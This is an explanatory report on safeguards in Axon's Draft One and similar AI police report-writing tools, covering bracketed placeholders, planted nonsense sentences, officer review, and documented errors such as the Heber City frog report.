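# Safeguards in AI police report-writing software, and whether officers heed them

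## How the software drafts a report and what the officer's review is meant to do

A police report is an officer's written account of an incident, including who called, what people at the scene said, and what the officer saw and did. It is usually the only written record of an arrest, a reported crime or a car crash. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spent more than four.

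Several companies now sell software that writes the first draft of a police report for the officer. The best known is Draft One, released in April 2024 by Axon, the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. Within minutes, Draft One turns the audio from an officer's camera into a narrative that looks finished. The officer must then check, complete and sign it. Axon and the departments that buy the software rely on that check to keep its mistakes out of criminal cases, and Axon has built a number of controls around the check. Whether those controls work depends partly on what the check consists of, which isn't entirely obvious.

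### From the recording to the filed report

Suppose a patrol officer answers a call from a woman about her former partner, and the officer's camera records the conversation. When the officer stops recording, the camera sends the audio to Axon Evidence, the company's online evidence store, where speech-recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps for drafting a report. The officer picks one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200, 300 to 500, or 600 to 800 words. The software then uses the transcript to generate prompts for missing details. The officer can answer or ignore the prompts, or add notes by typing or talking. If the agency allows it, the officer can skip the recording and have the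 software work from those notes alone.

A large language model, a program that produces text by predicting likely wording, then writes the narrative, by default in the first person ("I spoke with..."), as though the officer had written it. This narrative, before the officer changes anything, is the AI draft. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that examined police records and Axon's manuals in 2025, the model is a variant of ChatGPT and works only from the spoken words, without the video. A bruise, a smell of alcohol or a hand moving towards a pocket will therefore be missing unless someone mentioned it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see while the camera is running. In Security Management's *AI Meets Incident Reports*, Noah Spitzer-Williams, a product manager at Axon, defended the choice of audio by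 saying that in most minor incidents the crime is already over and the officer has come to interview people.

The officer sees a preview and either discards it or inserts it into a report and starts revising. Depending on which controls the agency has turned on, the officer may have to fill in or delete bracketed placeholders, remove planted nonsense sentences, or change a minimum share of the words. At the end, the officer types a name under an acknowledgement that the report is accurate. Agencies that use Axon's own records system then pass the report to a supervisor. Elsewhere, the officer copies the text and pastes it into another company's system. A spokesman for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that officers there typically paste the draft into a Word document, edit it there and then transfer the result, so much of the editing happens outside Axon's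 software.

Besides Axon, the Federation of American Scientists names Code Four, Truleo, Caseify, Central Square and several others. Products on the market differ mainly in their input. Some have the officer type in the facts, some interview the officer aloud, and some take body-camera recordings, with a few analysing the picture as well as the sound. With all of them, an officer then inspects the draft, changes it and signs it.

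By late 2026 hundreds of American police departments were using Draft One, out of roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the country. The Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) found it in use in Michigan, where departments are short of staff. Canada's federal police, the RCMP, have run a pilot, which CTV News described as still under review. Axon is not alone at this scale, either: the developers of a different system, described in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), were piloting it with 326 police agencies. ("ASR" is automatic speech recognition, the transcription step.)

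### Why a wrong sentence matters, and how one gets in

Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports* that nearly all convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, which often makes the police report the main account on which a case is resolved. At a trial, a defence lawyer can question the officer about a sentence in the report and play the recording to the jury. In a plea negotiation, the two sides may have little besides the report, so a false sentence from the AI draft can remain in it through to the conviction without anyone comparing it with the recording.

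Police reports also affect decisions made before any plea. Ferguson (2025), in the law review article *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, traces their role in decisions about probable cause, charges, pretrial detention, and the exclusion of evidence. Ferguson expects AI drafts to change practice most in misdemeanors and low-level felonies, because these cases get little further investigation and depend more on the officer's version of events.

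Even an error with no bearing on guilt can do damage, because the officer may have to swear to the report. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, warned police about an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. The Federation of American Scientists adds that defence lawyers can bring up such a mistake for years, whenever the reporting officer testifies.

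One way errors get into drafts is hallucination, where the software states something that nothing in the recording supports. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University generated police reports with three kinds of AI and found a hallucination in an assault case. They had entered that the victim was not taken to a medical facility, without giving a reason. In the report, the victim had refused to go. The invented detail is small and believable, and it changes how serious a reader thinks the injury was.

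Mistranscription happens a step earlier, when the speech-recognition software gets words wrong and the language model then builds on the errors. Wind, traffic and people talking over one another make this more likely, and transcription is less reliable for people who have accents or speak African American Vernacular English. The American Civil Liberties Union (2024) stressed in a white paper that the two kinds of error can compound each other, and that speech recognition, too, sometimes makes things up.

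Omissions include both details nobody said aloud and details somebody said that the model left out. A draft can also put events in the wrong order, which the Carnegie Mellon group calls an "event swap". The order can determine whether police acted lawfully. For example, it matters whether a driver consented before a search or after it.

Some mistakes don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In Heber City, Utah, the software drafted a report in which an officer turned into a frog. In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), a police sergeant there explained that Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Techdirt treats this as a hallucination, but the words were in the recording, and the software wrongly included them in the account of the incident. Nobody would file that report, as the Federation of American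 Scientists observes, but dialogue from a crime drama could blend into a burglary report unnoticed. EFF also worries that when people say "yeah" to show they are listening, a model could render it as agreement or a confession.

### Five activities that all pass for review

Fradella and White recount a test of Draft One, reported by Australia's ABC News in October 2026, in which an officer tried the tool on a past case. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. But on the body-camera footage, the woman had said there had been "no threats or anything like that".

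Suppose the officer who took the call about the former partner receives a draft with a similar sentence: *She told me he had threatened her before.* On the recording, she said he had not. Defenders and critics of AI drafts both speak of officers "reviewing" the text, but the word covers at least five activities, which would affect this sentence very differently.

| What the officer does | What becomes of the false sentence |
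|---|---|
| Opens the draft | It stays. |
| Skims it | It almost certainly stays, because it is grammatical and fits the kind of call. |
| Edits it | It stays unless an edit happens to touch it. The officer may correct a street name and add a description of the flat without going near it. |
| Checks each statement against memory | It comes out if the officer remembers her answer. |
| Checks each statement against the recording | It comes out when the officer plays the passage in which she answers. |

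Only the last two are verification, which means comparing the draft with what happened. An officer would need both to catch every type of error. The recording preserves answers that the officer has forgotten by the end of a shift with six other calls, and the officer may remember things the microphone didn't pick up, such as how the room looked or the reason for a search.

Reading the draft can influence an officer's memory of the event. When the software works straight from a recording, the officer may read its version before writing down any account of their own. Because memory is malleable, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that departments decide whether to allow this. An officer may also have no memory of the event to check the draft against. By default, Draft One works only on recordings assigned to the user, but an agency can change a setting so that officers can draft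 from any recording they have permission to access, including a colleague's.

Officers may be tempted to check a draft against the transcript instead of the recording, because reading is much quicker than listening. Axon's *Draft One* brochure promotes a view that puts the draft beside the transcript and the video, which makes it easy to look up a passage. Reading the transcript will expose a hallucination, because the supporting words will be absent, but it will not expose a transcription error. If the speech-recognition software dropped the word "no" from "no threats", the transcript and the draft would contain the same mistake. Some users cannot check the video at all. When an administrator creates a new user role in Axon Evidence, the permission to view video and images is off by default, and Axon notes in its manual that people in such a role can still read transcripts and generate drafts.

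Software can record when officers open a draft or change words in it, but not whether they check its sentences against their memory. Officers vouch for that check when they sign the default acknowledgement, which states that the report matches their recollection.

### The argument that review makes AI drafts safe

Nobody involved claims that the drafts are free of errors. Axon tells officers in capital letters that careful review is "YOUR responsibility" and warns them not to assume that a draft is complete or accurate. The case for safety is that an officer stands between the draft and the court, and that the controls keep the officer attentive. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

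1. The vendor offers a control that is meant to make officers review the draft.
2. The agency keeps the control on.
3. The control makes the officer read the draft.
4. An officer who reads the draft finds its errors.
5. Someone can tell if any of this fails.

The first four work in sequence, so losses at each step multiply. Suppose 100 AI drafts each contain one false statement, and take some invented but generous figures. Agencies keep a control on for 80% of the drafts, the control prompts officers to read 80% of those, and the officers who read them find 80% of the errors. The control then accounts for about 51 corrections. The other 49 false statements go into reports unless an officer catches them unprompted. Many officers may do so, and a conscientious one can verify every line with all the controls off, but those corrections are the officer's doing, so an agency cannot cite the control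 as its reason for confidence.

A control can get an officer to read every sentence attentively and still miss an error such as *She told me he had threatened her before*, because nothing about it looks wrong on the page. Finding it takes verification. What psychologists call automation bias, the inclination to accept a machine's output without enough checking, works against this. Even a diligent officer whose last fifty drafts were mostly right has some reason to expect the next one to be right too, and will look less hard. The Federation of American Scientists adds that spotting subtle mistakes in text that someone else wrote is difficult, and that few police officers have had any practice at it.

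The premise about detecting failure differs from the others because a report can be accurate whether or not anyone audits it. But an agency that cannot see whether its officers check their drafts will find out about unchecked drafts only when a case goes wrong, and such problems rarely become public when a case ends in a plea. Draft One originally kept no copy of the AI draft. Agencies can now choose to retain it, but the setting is off by default.

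Axon emphasizes the officer's responsibility more than any single control. It calls its approach "officer-in-the-loop". The software drafts the report, and officers must review the draft, fill in what is missing and sign for its accuracy before they can submit it. On this view, signing makes the officer the report's author, who answers for it exactly as for a typed one and faces the same cross-examination, and the same discipline if it is false. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors insist on this because they never want an officer on the witness stand to say "The AI wrote that, I didn't". Police departments take the same position. A spokeswoman in Boulder, Colorado, told Westword that every report remains "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who authors it.

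Officers have always written reports that nobody else verified, often hours later and from memory, and those reports contain errors too. Ferguson, who began as a sceptic, conceded to Security Management that a draft based on a recording might hold more information than an officer would recall, or might help the officer to remember. Axon also told the magazine about a double-blind study in which 24 experts rated reports that officers had written alone against reports that officers had edited from AI drafts. The edited drafts did as well or better on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. The listed criteria did not include agreement with the recording, which a rater who sees only the report cannot judge.

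Critics reply that making someone responsible for a check does not ensure that it happens. The ACLU grants that careful correction by officers would deal with the errors "in an ideal world" but asks how many will actually get through. EFF asks whether officers are really editing the drafts or "reflexively rubber-stamping" them to move on. Ferguson calls a human in the loop a good idea but says that "we're just not sure how it's working in practice".

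Responsibility changes behaviour when people expect to answer for their mistakes. Officers can be cross-examined about their reports, but mainly in the small share of cases that are contested. An officer whose report leads to a guilty plea will probably never be questioned about a particular sentence in it. But an officer who checks the report against a forty-minute recording must immediately spend most of forty minutes listening, and departments buy the software to save time.

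Draft One's language model first selects the facts and words, so the officer has to decide, sentence by sentence, whether an account they didn't compose is true. Sergeant Robert Younger of the Fort Collins police in Colorado, one of the first departments to test Draft One, took the opposite view, telling Security Management that revising an AI draft is "exactly the same process" as phoning in a report for someone else to type. Fort Collins officers used to dictate reports onto cassettes for a transcriptionist to type, then proofread the result weeks later. But they had already decided that each sentence they dictated was true and worth including, so the proofreading only had to catch typing errors.

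## Bracketed blanks that the officer must fill in or delete

According to Axon's *A closer look at Draft One*, the company instructs Draft One's language model to write an "[insert]" whenever the report seems to need a detail that the model doesn't have, such as a suspect's height or what the scene looked like. Each placeholder has the word INSERT and a short description of what is missing, all in square brackets. The officer must fill in or delete every placeholder before copying or submitting the text.

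### What the placeholders ask for

Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024), a marketing paper, opens with a sample draft about a traffic stop in a school zone. The draft is about 250 words long and has seven placeholders. The first, "[INSERT method of speed determination]", comes after the officer tells the driver that he was speeding. The transcript apparently didn't mention a radar gun or a speedometer, and a report that doesn't explain how the officer measured the speed gives a weak basis for the stop. Other placeholders are for the condition of the driver's licence, any checks the officer ran on it, and the reason for giving a warning instead of a ticket.

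Some of the seven blanks are less useful. One is for any final instructions or safety advice, although the draft already records two sentences earlier that the officer advised the driver to slow down. Another is for any additional actions after the warning, but there may have been none.

An Axon executive told prosecutors in a webinar that the company's instructions to the model cover when to prompt officers for more information. The ACLU white paper *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) argues that such instructions should be public. Axon's public manual does explain how the software handles a placeholder once it is in the draft. Clicking anywhere inside the brackets selects the whole statement, so the officer can type over it at once. An officer who tries to submit a report with a placeholder still in it gets an error message. The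 manual lists settings for most of the other controls but none for switching placeholders off, so this control doesn't depend on an agency's choice.

*AI Witness* (Kelley, 2025), the Westword article on Colorado departments, describes a demonstration by the police in Arvada. A department intern phoned in a made-up report of a stolen vehicle, and Officer Craig Smith recorded the seven-and-a-half-minute call on his body camera. The draft was ready about five minutes after he docked the camera, and each paragraph ended with a bracketed instruction such as "[INSERT observations of the parking lot and surrounding area]". Smith said he couldn't copy the text out until he had removed the brackets. He also changed the format of the dates and times and reordered the details about the vehicle, and he was satisfied with the report within ten minutes.

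The draft also had two mistakes, both of which Smith caught. The intern had spelled out her false surname as M-A-R-T-I-N-E-S, but the draft had "Martinez". She had mentioned leaving a vape pen plugged in, but the draft had "bank pen". The call was short and simple, Smith had finished it minutes earlier, and a journalist was there to see how the tool performed, so this was about the most favourable test an officer's review could get.

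### Whether deleting a placeholder is enough

Axon has given different accounts of what officers must do with the blanks. In *A closer look at Draft One*, it says officers "must manually fill in these blanks" before they can copy or submit anything. The marketing paper says more vaguely that officers cannot copy the narrative until they have "reviewed and updated" every section that lacks information. But Police Magazine's launch coverage, *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024), lists two ways to satisfy the requirement, "either adding more information or removing the placeholder". EFF likewise found that officers can quickly delete the placeholders.

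The current manual, dated May 2026, supports the second version. The only condition it gives is that no placeholder may remain. It also lets agencies require officers to change a minimum share of a draft's words. Adding new text in place of a placeholder counts towards that share, but removing the placeholder doesn't, a distinction that would make little sense if officers had to fill in every blank. So an officer can delete every placeholder, add nothing, and still copy the report.

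Officers have slightly less reason to delete placeholders if their agency has turned on the minimum-change setting. Suppose the agency requires changes to 10% of a 400-word draft, or about 40 words. An officer could meet the requirement by replacing five placeholders with eight words each, but deleting all five would not count towards it. An officer who deletes them can still reach 10% by cutting or moving other sentences, since both count as changes. Agencies can also set the requirement to only warn the officer.

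Allowing deletion is reasonable, because officers with nothing to report would otherwise have to type filler, and a few might make something up. In the Arvada demonstration, for example, the theft was invented, so there may have been no parking lot for Smith to observe, and deleting the placeholder would have been the honest response. But deletion also loses information. A prosecutor who reads "I saw no injuries" knows that the officer looked, but if the officer deletes "[INSERT any injuries observed]", the prosecutor cannot know whether the officer saw no injuries or didn't bother to answer.

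The rule may also affect when officers clear the placeholders. Officers in Aurora typically edit in a Word document, and they have to clear every placeholder before they can paste the whole draft there. An officer who means to add the details later therefore has a reason to delete the placeholders first.

### Clearing every blank without reading the draft

Placeholders prompt the officer for facts that the audio didn't supply, such as a smell, a distance or the look of a room. Axon also presents them as evidence of proofreading. Its answer to the question "How do you ensure proofreading?" begins with the placeholders, and Police Magazine lists them under "Controls to ensure proofreading".

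The claim about proofreading is easy to test on an example. Take the officer who answered the call about a former partner, and suppose Draft One produced this (invented) narrative:

> I spoke with the caller at her front door. [INSERT caller's appearance] She said her former partner had knocked at about 6:00 PM and asked for some tools. [INSERT condition of the door] She told him to go away. She told me he had threatened her before. He left when a neighbour came out. [INSERT description of the neighbour] She did not know where he was staying. [INSERT any injuries observed] I gave her a case number. [INSERT any steps completed after the recording ended]

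As before, the sentence about earlier threats is false.

A conscientious officer fills in all five brackets. The caller was calm but kept glancing at the stairs. The door was undamaged, and the neighbour was a man in his sixties. The officer saw no injuries, and afterwards drove around the block without finding the former partner. These answers are true and improve the report, but the officer needed only a memory of the scene and the words inside the brackets to write them. The software now allows the officer to copy the text, although it still contains the false sentence. An officer in a hurry could have reached the same point by deleting all five brackets.

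However, people who fill in a blank usually glance at the surrounding text to make their words fit. If this officer read the sentences directly before and after each placeholder, that would cover six of the draft's seven sentences, all except the false one, though the example is contrived in that respect. In Axon's sample traffic stop, seven of the nine sentences are next to a placeholder, so an officer who filled in all seven blanks with some care would probably read most of the draft. Placeholders will prompt less reading in a long draft that has few of them, and less still if the officer deletes them.

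The false sentence could have survived even right beside a placeholder, because an officer can read a sentence without checking whether it is true. The placeholders also don't direct attention to the most likely errors, since the model inserts them where it detects missing information, not where it generates something false. "Martinez" and "bank pen" appeared as ordinary text in the Arvada draft because the software had produced a name and an object, although both were wrong. Officers who get used to seeing missing information marked may assume that the unmarked text is sound, though nobody seems to have studied this.

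Clearing the placeholders shows only that no bracketed instruction remained when the officer copied or submitted the text. Planted nonsense sentences are a somewhat harder test because they have no brackets, so the officer has to find them among the real sentences.

Even the block depends on software that can fail. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, one of its first Draft One customers, that its engineers had found a fault. EFF learned from public records that the fault had let officers get past the guardrails meant to deter them from submitting AI drafts unread on at least three occasions. EFF doesn't identify the guardrails, so it's unclear whether the fault affected placeholders.

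### How often officers fill them in

No public data show how often officers fill in placeholders and how often they delete them. Axon hasn't published a figure, and it seems no police agency has either. Kelley doesn't report how many placeholders Smith filled in at Arvada.

Outsiders cannot tell from the records they can usually get what an officer did with a placeholder. In a guide to requesting Draft One records, EFF found that the system logged only draft requests, signed acknowledgements and changes to settings. Axon has since added log entries about stored drafts, but none about how officers handled placeholders. The finished report doesn't help much either, because a sentence about the state of a door could be an officer's answer to a placeholder or part of the original draft, and a deleted placeholder leaves no trace in it.

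Agencies that keep the AI draft could now compare a few hundred drafts with the filed reports and count how often officers filled in or deleted the placeholders. The stored draft leaves out anything the software adds after the model has finished, such as planted nonsense sentences, but it should include the placeholders because the model writes them. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a plan for software to compare AI drafts with finished reports and learn each agency's preferred style. The system would keep only patterns found in more than 60% of an agency's draft-report pairs and delete its working copies within six hours. Axon describes this as a way to reduce editing, and the plan doesn't include counting placeholders.

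A deletion rate alone would be hard to interpret. If officers deleted 70% of placeholders, they might have ignored useful prompts, or the model might have inserted placeholders for safety advice that the draft already covered. A useful study would also have to check the recordings, or ask the officers, to see whether there was anything to add.

### The facts a microphone misses

The best argument for placeholders is that they can add first-hand observations that an audio-only draft lacks. Stanley, who calls placeholders a "purported" safeguard and opposes AI drafts altogether, explains why such observations matter better than Axon does. An officer takes in a scene with all five senses and also judges whether someone is hostile or meek, frightened or bold. Stanley argues that a body camera cannot record that experience, which may determine whether prosecutors file charges. A placeholder at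 least prompts the officer to describe it while the incident is still fresh.

Some placeholders also prompt the officer to give reasons. The white paper discusses Ferguson's argument that having to write down why they stopped or searched someone reminds officers of the legal limits on their power, and that AI drafts weaken this discipline. A placeholder such as "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]" preserves a little of that discipline if the officer fills it in.

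Axon's claim that placeholders help to prevent hallucinations is also plausible. A model with no way to mark a gap may fill it with a guess, such as the made-up refusal attributed to the victim in the Carnegie Mellon assault report. A placeholder for the reason would have been correct there. Placeholders can prevent such errors before the officer reads the draft, but only if the model detects that a fact is missing.

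Officers can supply the same details earlier. Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, told the Daily Press that officers there now speak their observations aloud when they arrive, which Collier credits with making reports more accurate. This works better for visible details, such as a dented bumper, than for an officer's suspicion that someone within earshot is lying. Axon (2025) has also introduced Smart Suggestions, questions about details such as the location, the reason for a stop or visual cues, which officers can answer before the software writes the draft.

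Asking officers questions before they see the draft prevents it from influencing their answers. By the time officers reach a placeholder, what they have read may already have coloured their memory. An officer who has just read that a man had threatened the caller before may remember and describe her as more frightened than she seemed at the door. But when the questions come first, the model works the answers into its own prose, so the officer has to check those sentences too, whereas text typed over a placeholder goes into the report in the officer's own words.

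## Nonsense sentences planted to catch officers who do not read

Draft One can also hide absurd sentences in a narrative for the officer to find and delete, if the agency turns on a setting called "Intentionally insert obvious errors for removal". Stanley gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. Examples in Axon's May 2026 manual include an international spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels" and a criminal who has to "walk the plank in a community pool". The officer cannot copy the narrative or submit the report until they have removed every planted sentence.

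The planted sentences can appear anywhere in a report, so the only sure way to find them is to look at every sentence. But an officer can recognize them without remembering the call or playing the recording, because a sentence about squirrel spies, for example, would be out of place in any report about a stolen bicycle.

Draft One adds the planted sentences when the officer inserts the draft into the report and starts revising, so they don't appear in the preview that officers see first. An officer who reads the preview carefully still has to go through the text again to find them. Deleting them doesn't count towards the minimum share of words that some agencies require officers to change. The stored original also leaves out the planted sentences, so anyone who finds an absurdity there will know that the language model wrote it.

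### Which agencies turn the setting on

Axon has offered planted sentences since it launched Draft One. In OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024), Axon product manager Noah Spitzer-Williams described a feature to "sprinkle in obvious errors" that the officer has to remove. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding in 2024 that feedback on the feature was "not-great" and that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

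Axon seems not to have published any figure since then, but it has kept the feature. According to the 2026 manual, administrators "can enable" it, which implies that it is off by default, though Axon doesn't say so.

Journalists have found three agencies that used the setting and three that had it off. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* reports that in Colorado, the police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it, while Arvada and Westminster had disabled it. Officer Craig Smith therefore presumably caught "Martinez" and "bank pen" in the Arvada demonstration without planted nonsense to keep him alert. In Utah, the Summit County Sheriff's Office had the setting on during a trial, and the Heber City police had it off. Six agencies in two states are too few to show whether most departments still refuse to use it.

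In the most informative of these cases, six Summit County patrol deputies used Draft One for 90 days with nonsense sentences planted in every report. Sergeant Skyler Talbot said in The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) that the setting "really forced the deputy to go through, read the report" and correct it. Talbot considered the setting necessary if the office was going to adopt Draft One. But the software saved less time with the setting on, and the office decided that paying for it wasn't "fiscally responsible".

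If Talbot is right, some of the time Draft One saves at other agencies is time officers would otherwise spend reading the draft. But the evidence for this is thin. The office doesn't appear to have published any timings, and Talbot also cited its size and number of calls. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One too, after a 90-day trial, because it didn't save significant time. Westword doesn't mention planted sentences in that case. The software may save less time than some agencies expect, whatever their settings.

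Some agencies may not know that they have the choice. Parker Sever, Heber City's police chief, told The Park Record that he was unaware of the setting and would have to look into its value. Agencies that have knowingly turned it off have said little publicly about why, so their reasons mostly have to be inferred. Lost time is probably one, given Summit County's experience. Annoyance is probably another, especially among conscientious officers, who would read the draft anyway and have to delete the nonsense sentences several times a shift.

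Agencies may also fear that an absurd sentence will end up in a sworn report. The software should block such text, but the block could fail, as unspecified guardrails did in the fault that EFF uncovered. Even if the block always works, a defence lawyer could ask an officer in court to confirm that the department's software deliberately puts false statements into its drafts, and some chiefs may prefer to avoid that.

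A better count is possible because Axon's software logs every change to the settings, and EFF has already obtained some agencies' settings through public records requests.

### Fictional bombs in airport baggage

When an officer leaves a draft unchanged, the agency cannot tell whether the officer missed an error or the draft had none. Planting a false sentence solves this problem, because the agency then knows that any officer who leaves it in has missed an error.

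Airports use the same idea to test the security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage. These screeners look for bombs, guns and knives but hardly ever see one, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to the images of some passengers' bags. The fictional threats make targets less rare and give screeners regular feedback. Airports also use them to measure each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats that the screener detects. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners whose hit rate is too low to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

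The method depends on the fictional threats looking real, because otherwise screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) measured how often the threats look artificial. The researchers first interviewed nine screeners about what gave the fakes away. Some described weapons that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or that lay at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. Others described scenes that made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

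The researchers then took 600 images from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport, half from winter and half from summer, and had 51 of its screeners rate them on seven-point scales. At least 12 screeners rated each image. They judged 24% of the images to have a visible flaw in the weapon's position or angle, 26% to show an unrealistic scenario, and 34% to have at least one of these problems. Images with a weapon among loose items in a tray looked unrealistic far more often (65%) than those with a weapon in a bag (8%).

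Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the fictional threats on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that this probably overstates the share of real threats they would find, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The researchers still consider the system useful, partly because screeners who detect more of the fictional threats also do better on a separate certification test. So the hit rate can still help to rank screeners.

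Draft One's planted sentences differ from this system in two ways. Airports try to make their test items resemble real threats, and researchers treat it as a defect when a third of them don't, whereas Axon makes its test items absurd on purpose. Airports also record how well screeners do, but Axon's logs don't show when an officer tries to copy a draft with a planted sentence still in it. The software blocks that officer until they find and delete the sentence, which leaves the same record as if they had found it on the first reading.

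### How much a deleted squirrel reveals

Jon Peha, who organised the Carnegie Mellon research on AI police reports, raises the main objection in the Federation of American Scientists memo. Peha argues that Axon's planted errors may have limited effect because they are unlike the errors AI is likely to make, but adds that this needs testing. Prosecutors in King County had a similar worry about officers' review in general. When they refused to accept AI-drafted narratives, they noted that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review", Westword reported. A planted sentence about a squirrel spy ring is much easier to notice than errors of that kind.

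The kind of planted error matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 200 officers each review a draft with one planted error. Half skim and half read carefully, and the software, unlike Draft One, records who removes the error on the first attempt. If the error is an absurd sentence, which is easy to spot, 90% of skimmers and 99% of careful readers catch it. If it is a realistic error, which is harder to spot, 20% of skimmers and 70% of careful readers catch it.

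| | Absurd sentence | Realistic error |
|---|---|---|
| Skimmers who catch it | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Careful readers who catch it | 99 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Skimmers among all who catch it | 90 of 189 (about 48%) | 20 of 90 (about 22%) |
| Skimmers among all who miss it | 10 of 11 (about 91%) | 80 of 110 (about 73%) |

Before the test, the chance that any given officer is a skimmer is 50%. If the officer removes an absurd sentence, the chance becomes

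0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

The agency learns almost nothing when an officer removes a nonsense sentence, because skimmers do so nearly as often as careful readers. If the officer removes a realistic error, the chance that the officer skimmed the report falls to about 22%, which gives the agency reason to be more confident that the officer read it carefully.

Failing the test is much more revealing than passing it. An officer who overlooks a planted sentence about a squirrel is very probably a skimmer, so these sentences could identify the worst cases, although in this example each test would catch only 10 of the 100 skimmers. But an agency can learn who failed only if the software records it. Draft One makes every officer try again until the sentence is gone, so all 200 officers have passed by the time they file their reports, and the chance that any given officer skimmed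 is still 50%.

Keeping score over many drafts would make even absurd sentences useful. If each officer reviewed twenty drafts with one planted sentence in each, about 12 of the 100 skimmers would catch all twenty, compared with about 82 of the 100 careful readers. An officer with a perfect score would have about a 13% chance of being a skimmer. This assumes that skimmers keep missing one absurd sentence in ten. In practice, they would probably get better at spotting the absurd sentences without reading the rest more carefully, much as airport screeners might learn to recognise the fakes.

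Planted sentences may still change how officers read, even if they measure it badly. An officer who expects the software to block an unread draft has a reason to look at every line, and may then notice "bank pen". Talbot's account of the deputies in Summit County supports this. But an officer looking for nonsense only has to check whether each sentence is absurd, and *She told me he had threatened her before* sounds plausible whether or not it is true. Comparing the errors left in reports with the setting on and off would show how much planted sentences help, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

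### Planting errors that look real

Peha's memo suggests a harder test, in which police departments could plant errors "of the kind that AI is likely to produce" and monitor whether officers correct them. If a few officers keep missing the errors, they may need more training, but if many do, the department may have a wider problem. Peha offers this as one possibility for research into quality control, alongside monthly audits that compare reports with video.

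In the call about the former partner, such a test might deliberately plant the false sentence about earlier threats. A planted sentence has to be known to be false, because a plausible detail chosen at random, such as an undamaged door, might be true, and the officer would be right to leave it in. It therefore has to contradict something in the recording, for instance by reversing the caller's answer or moving the former partner's visit from six o'clock to eight. Such changes are also the most likely to harm someone if they stay in the report.

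With the figures above, officers would miss 110 of the 200 realistic errors, compared with 11 of the 200 absurd ones. Any planted accusation they missed would stay in the report. Airports don't have this problem, because there is no real gun in the bag when a screener misses a fictional one.

When an officer misses a planted error, the software could record the miss and then remove the error before the officer can copy the text, which should work in most cases. It could fail if the officer has reworded the sentence or added another that depends on it, such as a remark that the caller seemed frightened because of the earlier threats. The officer might also remember the false statement after it is removed and later testify to it. The software would have to identify the false statement to the officer immediately, and even that might not undo the effect completely.

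Departments could avoid these dangers by planting realistic errors only in practice drafts from old or staged cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe a similar alternative for airports, in which staff combine weapons and baggage into images in advance and check that they look realistic. In the Carnegie Mellon exercise, experienced officers missed many errors in prewritten reports, so practice drafts can be hard enough. But officers know that practice drafts are a test, so the results don't show how they read the sixth draft of a busy shift, which is what a department most needs to know.

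### The frog in Heber City

The Utah draft that said an officer had turned into a frog was, in effect, an unplanned test of whether officers read their drafts. It is the best-known error in an AI police report, but the published accounts don't settle who caught it or when.

The story spread from FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, which reported in December 2025 that the software had written earlier that month that a Heber City officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel told the station about the Disney film and said, "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports." His remark implies that someone corrected the text, but FOX 13 News doesn't report who noticed the frog or whether the officer had already signed. Other outlets used their own words for the stage at which the line appeared. Police1 wrote that the report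 "initially stated" the claim and that the department then edited it. Law Officer's *Did A Police Officer Turn Into A Frog?* (2026) placed the line in a "draft report", and Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) placed it in the program's "summary". All three relied on the FOX 13 interview, so they don't confirm one another.

Sever told a different version to the Heber City Council in late October, before the city's own trial had begun. According to The Park Record, he said the draft came from the police in West Jordan, where the chief's son-in-law works, and that something like "Harry Potter" was on television. In this draft, the officer turned into a frog, and then a magic book appeared and began granting wishes. Sever said he had read the report and that it looked as if an officer had written it until he got to that part. There may have been two such reports, or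 one story may have changed as people retold it.

Someone most likely noticed the frog in a draft and removed it before anyone filed the report. None of these outlets reports that it reached a prosecutor or a court. It is also unclear which software produced the error. Techdirt blames Draft One, but Heber City was also testing Code Four, and FOX 13 News doesn't clearly attribute the error to either. If it was Draft One, the frog was probably not one of Axon's planted sentences, because the department had that setting turned off.

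Turning the setting on would not have guaranteed that the officer removed the frog. Axon says the setting blocks officers from copying a report that still contains sentences the software planted, but the frog would have been part of the model's own draft. An officer who had deleted all the squirrels could then have copied a report with a frog in it. Officers who learn that the software stops them when nonsense remains might even take the absence of an error message as a sign that the draft has no mistakes.

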